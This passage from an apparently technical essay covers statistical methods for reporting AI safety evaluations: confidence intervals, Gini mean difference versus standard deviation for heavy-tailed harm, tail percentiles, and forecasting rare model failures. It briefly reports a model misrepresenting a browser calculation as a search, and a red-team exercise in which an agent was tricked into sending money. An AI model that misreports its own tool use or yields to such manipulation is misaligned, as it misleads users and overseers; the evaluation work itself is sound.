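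Later work mostly supports Wilson's interval but doesn't treat it as the only good choice. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for the success rates of AI agents and describes its coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs. The interval is still imprecise with so few runs, though, and its upper end is 56% when all three fail. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson's coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. It prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures before applying the standard formula. That interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%.

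In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns, based on simulations, against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software chooses an interval method by score type and sample size, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This minimum is more a convention than a mathematical threshold, but it would exclude many expert red-team exercises.

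An interval based on s can fail when severe scores are rare, even if the scale is bounded. Suppose one in 200 of a model's outputs scores 10 on a 1–10 severity scale and the rest score 1, so the true mean is 1.045. About 61% of samples of 100 contain only 1s, so s is zero and gives no estimate of the uncertainty. Anderson's bound still works because it uses the range of the scale, and for these samples it allows a mean of up to about 2.2.

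None of these intervals accounts for the judge's errors. Arawjo found that running statistical tests directly on a language model's scores produces too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores the risk is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with human raters. A large evaluation gives a very narrow interval around the judge's average, so even a small consistent bias can look like a real difference between models. Arawjo corrects for this with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a subset of outputs that humans have also scored and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the interval. The software's minimum of 15 applies to the human scores too. With a heavy-tailed metric, a subset of 15 would probably contain none of the extreme outputs, where the judge's mistakes could change the mean most.

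## Choosing the figures to print beside the mean

Besides the mean and its error bar, a report needs a measure of spread. If the metric may have a heavy tail, the report also needs figures about the worst outputs, because neither σ nor g describes them.

### The case for g

The main argument for g is that it can be finite when σ is infinite. *Gini's Mean Difference* (Yitzhaki, 2003) presents g as a superior measure of variability for non-normal distributions. Mohammed cites that paper on behalf of insurers, who routinely fit Pareto-type curves to liability, catastrophe and cyber losses. An insurer that charges the expected loss plus a multiple of σ cannot set a premium when σ is infinite, but it can if it uses a multiple of g instead, provided that the mean is finite.

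g also has a simple meaning in terms of harm. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so the average harm of the worse of two random outputs is

E[max(X, X′)] = μ + g/2.

The red team's 20 losses have a mean of 10 dollars and a mean absolute difference (g) of 19.1 dollars, so the worse of two attempts costs about 19.5 dollars on average. The standard deviation (σ) has no comparable interpretation for skewed data.

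Mohammed's third argument applies when someone ranks models by the mean plus a penalty for spread. Suppose every output of model A does one unit of harm, while model B does one unit in 80% of outputs and none in the rest. B is never worse than A, but the mean plus σ is 1 for A and 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for B, so B ranks as more dangerous. Any positive multiple of σ, however small, can cause such a reversal. The mean plus g/2 is 1 for A and 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96 for B, so B ranks as safer. A penalty of g/2 or a smaller multiple of g never ranks a model as worse for doing less harm, but larger multiples can.

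### The case against g

In *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, Sabiou Inoua argues that a robust summary of a heavy-tailed variable is necessarily a poor one. Robustness helps when a few recording errors have distorted the data. But the extremes of a heavy-tailed distribution are genuine and make up a large part of the total, so a measure that gives them little weight misdescribes the distribution.

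The objection rests on the variance's greater sensitivity to extreme scores. Inoua therefore considers the variance a more faithful measure of dispersion for power laws, and even sees it as an advantage that the variance can be infinite. When it is, the sample variance s² fluctuates wildly between samples, which is a sign that an average represents the distribution badly.

The mean absolute difference, g, distinguishes the two distributions in Inoua's example, so the example is weaker evidence against g than it seems. The distributions are an exponential and a Pareto with α = 1.5, and both have a Gini index of 0.5. Because the Gini index is g divided by twice the mean, g equals the mean in each case, which is 2/3 for the exponential and 3 for the Pareto.

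The objection still holds if the example changes slightly. An exponential distribution with a mean of 3 has a g of 3, and the Pareto distribution has the same mean and g. Yet the chance of a score above 100 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the exponential and 0.001 for the Pareto. g doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on pairs of outputs. The worse of two outputs averages 4.5 under both distributions, but the worst of 100 averages 15.6 under the exponential and 57.8 under the Pareto.

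σ does separate the two, since it is 3 for the exponential and infinite for the Pareto. In practice, though, evaluators have only s. With exponential scores, s would usually be between 2.4 and 3.6 for 200 outputs and very close to 3.0 for 20,000. The two laboratories found 4.4 and 10.7, and someone who saw both reports would have reason to suspect a heavy tail. Someone who saw only one would have no sign of instability, because a single s doesn't show how much s varies between samples. Printing s and g together helps a little. The larger laboratory's s would be more than three times its g, whereas the two are equal for an exponential distribution, so a few scores must account for most of its s.

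Inoua proposes a different statistic, the variance divided by the average squared score. It is always between 0 and 1 and, unlike s, converges as an infinite-variance sample grows. For the laboratories it would be 0.71 and 0.93, compared with 0.5 for an exponential distribution. However, it approaches 1 for every tail index α below 2, so in large samples it hardly distinguishes 1.1 from 1.9. A rare event with no heavy tail can also produce a value near 1. For a yes-or-no harm that occurs 1% of the time, the statistic is 0.99.

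The objection is right about what g leaves out, but s would not supply it either. How much the omission matters depends on whether a large harm is worse than several small ones with the same total. If ten losses of 100 dollars are as bad as one of 1,000, the mean already gives large losses the right weight, and g describes the variation reasonably well. But if one catastrophe is worse than many small harms that add up to the same amount, readers need to know how likely a catastrophe is, which no measure of overall spread provides.

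### Figures that separate the two distributions

| Figure | Exponential, mean 3 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| g | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 95th percentile | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 99th percentile | 13.8 | 21.5 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 16.8 | 64.6 |
| Share of all harm from the worst 1% | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Chance of a score above 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 |
| Median largest score in 1,000 outputs | 21.8 | 128 |

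The 95th percentile is higher for the exponential distribution than for the Pareto, so a report that stopped there would make the more dangerous model look safer. The exponential has the higher scores from about the 36th to the 97th percentile, and the Pareto overtakes it only in the worst 3% of outputs. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because it averages all the scores beyond the percentile. For the worst 5% of outputs, it is 12.0 for the exponential and 22.1 for the Pareto.

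g can also separate the two distributions if evaluators calculate it only from the tail. Among the worst 1% of scores, g is 3 for the exponential and 64.6 for the Pareto. Furman, in *Gini-Type Measures of Risk and Variability*, introduces a risk measure in this spirit, the Gini Shortfall, which is designed to capture variability within the right tail. It requires only a finite mean, whereas an earlier measure based on the standard deviation of the tail does not have this advantage. Inoua's objection therefore applies to g as a summary of all outputs, and much less to g as a summary of the worst ones.

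### How much data each tail figure needs

An exceedance rate is the share of outputs above a fixed threshold. If the true rate is p, a sample of n outputs contains np outputs above the threshold on average, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). Measuring a rate of 0.001 to within about a third therefore takes 10,000 outputs, and measuring it to within a tenth takes 100,000. Ruling out a thin tail can take much less data. Under the Pareto distribution, 1,000 outputs have a 63% chance of including a score above 100, which would be practically impossible under the exponential.

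A sample needs at least 299 outputs to put any upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. With 1,000 outputs, the interval from the 17th largest to the 4th largest score contains the true value about 96% of the time, whatever the distribution. The standard error at that sample size is about 0.9 for the exponential and 4.5 for the Pareto, so their 99th percentiles, 13.8 and 21.5, would still be hard to tell apart. With 10,000 outputs, the standard errors fall to 0.3 and 1.4, and the difference is clear.

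Expected shortfall is harder to estimate. Evaluators can calculate it from 1,000 outputs by averaging the ten largest scores, but under the Pareto distribution the result would typically be about 50, when the true value is 64.6. With 20,000 outputs it would be about 59. Like the mean, it has no reliable interval without an assumption about the tail, and it is infinite whenever the mean is. Exceedance rates and percentiles have neither problem, so they are safer when evaluators know little about the tail.

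The largest observed score can be reported for a sample of any size, but it tends to rise with the number of outputs. With 20 outputs, its median is 9.5 for the Pareto distribution and 10.1 for the exponential, so in a small red-team exercise the largest score would not distinguish the two. Every report on uncapped harm should include it because it describes an output the model actually produced, but readers should not compare it between samples of different sizes.

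More efficient sampling can reduce the data needed to estimate an exceedance rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt makes a model produce extremely long or repetitive output. Its method scores a first batch of prompts, keeps the most severe fraction, generates new prompts in the same region and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the fourth batch exceeds the threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, using only the models' responses.

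An exceedance rate is meaningful only when reported with the distribution of prompts used to measure it. Eshra and colleagues build their prompts by picking tokens from a second model's vocabulary, and their estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They describe the results as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in real use. The same caution applies to an exceedance rate from any red-team exercise, since attackers choose prompts that are likely to cause harm.

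### When even the mean may be infinite

If α could be 1 or less, as it could for some kinds of cyber loss, the mean and g may both be infinite. Evaluators can then replace the mean with the median and describe the spread in one of three ways:

- The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Other quantile ranges, such as the 10th to the 90th, work in the same way.
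- The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median.
- A trimmed L-moment discards extremes from small groups of scores before averaging. To calculate the simplest one for spread, take four random scores, drop the smallest and the largest, and average the gap between the other two over all such groups. The second trimmed L-moment is half of this average.

The trimmed gap is finite whenever α is above one half. The larger of the two remaining scores exceeds x only if at least two of the four scores do, so its tail index is 2α.

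| Measure | Exponential, mean 3 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 0.8 (infinite mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Median absolute deviation | 1.4 | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed gap | 1.5 | 0.77 | 4.2 |

All three measures are finite in every column, but Inoua's objection applies most strongly to them. Each gives the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 at most about half the spread of the exponential, although the Pareto produces far worse extremes. The median absolute deviation is lower than the exponential's even for the distribution with an infinite mean. At least g gives the first two distributions the same value.

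The red team's losses show the same problem. The trimmed gap for the 20 attempts is 1.8 dollars, and it would not change if the largest loss were a million dollars instead of 160. These measures describe ordinary outputs, so a safety report that uses them should print exceedance rates and the largest loss next to them. An exceedance rate is finite and has a valid interval however heavy the tail is, so it is the most useful figure when the mean may be infinite.

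### How forecasts of rare behaviour present the tail

Developers often want to know about failures too rare to appear in an evaluation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given query produces a harmful output, which is informative even if no sampled output was harmful. They transform the probabilities into the risk scores that Schwarzer and Niekum later used, fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They present the result as three figures:

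- Worst-query risk is the highest probability of harm among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once.

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

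Their comparison method directly tests whether a mean and a standard deviation can predict the tail. It calculates both from all the risk scores, then extrapolates by assuming a normal distribution. The table gives the average errors for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, converted here from logarithms to factors.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Mean and standard deviation of all scores |
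|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 times | 250 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 300 times |

For behaviour frequency, the second method became less accurate as the evaluation grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. More data made the mean and standard deviation more precise, but the assumed tail shape was still wrong. Using g in place of s would not have helped, because the forecast would still come from a normal distribution. The second method also underestimated worst-query risk, the more dangerous error in a safety report, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

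Even the better method's forecasts had large errors, and Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates to future work. The forecasts depend on only ten scores and assume that the evaluation contains the same kinds of query as deployment. They were too low for every model that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on toxic prompts, so a report should not present them as upper limits.

Angell and colleagues forecast a related figure, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability of harm above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold, this chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries and predicted the other 70% well. But the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the test is weak evidence that the forecasts would hold for new kinds of requests.

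A more direct approach is to replay real conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, regenerated the last response in past ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They report each rate per 100,000 turns and compare the forecast with the rate after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher.

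Readers learn more from past errors published in this way than they would from a standard deviation across the 20 categories. But OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red-teaming for those. When a category has no cases, Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count to calculate ratios. Zero cases in 100,000 turns then become a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, and a report that prints such a figure should say that nobody observed the behaviour.

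### What reporting guidance asks for

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without its checklist. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much computation. NeurIPS also asks them to state strong assumptions, including independence and large-sample approximations, and to consider what happens if these fail. That answer should include any assumption of finite variance.

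Under the 2024 wording of the checklist's guidance on error bars, authors should state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, what source of variation it covers and how they calculated it. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend beyond the possible values. These requirements are sensible, but a paper can meet them all with a mean and a standard error and still give no information about the worst outputs. NIST's guidance also emphasizes the precision of the average.

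Recent system cards mostly give rates, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 omits the number of prompts. OpenAI's cards include a set called Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that previously caused misbehaviour. Rates on such prompts are useful for stress-testing, but they don't estimate how often users will see a failure. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least half. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, and replayed conversations predicted it in 12.

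Research papers don't consistently report the worst cases either. A pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found worst-case or adversarial results in four of ten alignment papers (95% interval 17% to 69%). Nine of the ten discussed remaining risks or uncertainty in prose. The sample is small and only one person coded it, so the pilot supports only the modest conclusion that authors mention uncertainty more often than they measure it in the tail.

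### A model entry for the 20 attempts

The entry below reports the red team's 20 attempts to trick an agent into sending money. It assumes that the team fixed the number of attempts and the 100-dollar threshold in advance and started each attempt afresh with a different prompt. A real entry would also give the model version, the date, and the attackers' experience and tools.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
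| Attempts | 20 planned, 20 completed, none excluded |
| Losses in dollars | 0 (twelve attempts), 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 160 |
| Attempts with any loss | 8 of 20, or 40% (exact 95% interval: 19% to 64%) |
| Attempts that lost more than 100 dollars | 1 of 20, or 5% (exact 95% interval: 0.1% to 25%) |
| Mean loss | 10.0 dollars, of which the largest loss contributes 8.0 |
| Mean absolute difference, g = E\|X − X′\| | 19.1 dollars |
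| Sample standard deviation, s (divisor n − 1) | 35.6 dollars |
| The same figures without the largest loss | Mean 2.1, g 3.7, s 4.8 |
| Not estimated | Interval for the mean, 99th percentile, worst-1% average, tail index |

The list of losses is the most useful line, because readers can calculate every other figure from it. It takes up less space than most summaries, and teams have little reason to leave it out of a report on fifty attempts or fewer. They can publish the losses even when the details of an attack are sensitive.

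The entry gives no interval for the mean because the usual one would be misleading. The standard error is 8.0, so the interval would run from about −6 to 26 dollars. But a loss can't be negative, and the sample doesn't set an upper limit on losses. If the agent's account had a spending limit, the team could state it and use it to calculate an interval.

Printing g gives readers a measure of spread that remains meaningful even if the losses have infinite variance. Printing s as well lets them compare the result with older reports that print only s, provided that the sample sizes are similar. The line without the largest loss is there to discourage readers from giving either figure much weight.

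A larger evaluation can fill in the last line. With 20,000 severity scores, the list would move to a data file, and the report could print the 99th percentile with its interval, the average of the worst 1%, and the number of scores above 10, 100 and 1,000. At α = 1.5, those counts would average about 632, 20 and 0.6. The first two would give usable rates, but the third would mainly show that there are too few scores above 1,000 to estimate a rate. A graph of the survival function shows all these rates together and lets readers choose a threshold.

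### Errors a reviewer should catch

Most mistakes in such an entry are visible from the printed figures or from a short question to the evaluators.

- The report prints "10 ± 35.6" or "MAD" without naming the measure.
- The number of outputs is missing.
- The value of g is half what it should be, because the software uses the other definition. For the 20 losses it would be 9.5, which makes s/g equal to 3.7. That is impossible with 20 attempts, since the ratio can't exceed 2.24.
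- Someone deleted or clipped an outlier. The reviewer should compare the planned and reported numbers of attempts and ask what happened to crashed runs, which may be the most harmful ones.
- The report gives a percentile that the sample can't support. Common software returns 133.4 as the 99th percentile of the 20 losses by drawing a line between 20 and 160. No attempt lost that amount, and the true percentile could be far higher.
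- The evaluators chose the threshold after seeing the scores. If they had moved it from 100 to 200 dollars, the count of severe losses would have dropped from one to zero.
- One table gives g for some models and s for others, or compares models at very different sample sizes.
- The report presents a rate from prompts selected for difficulty as the rate that users will experience. The reviewer should ask how the evaluators chose the prompts and how many different ones they used.
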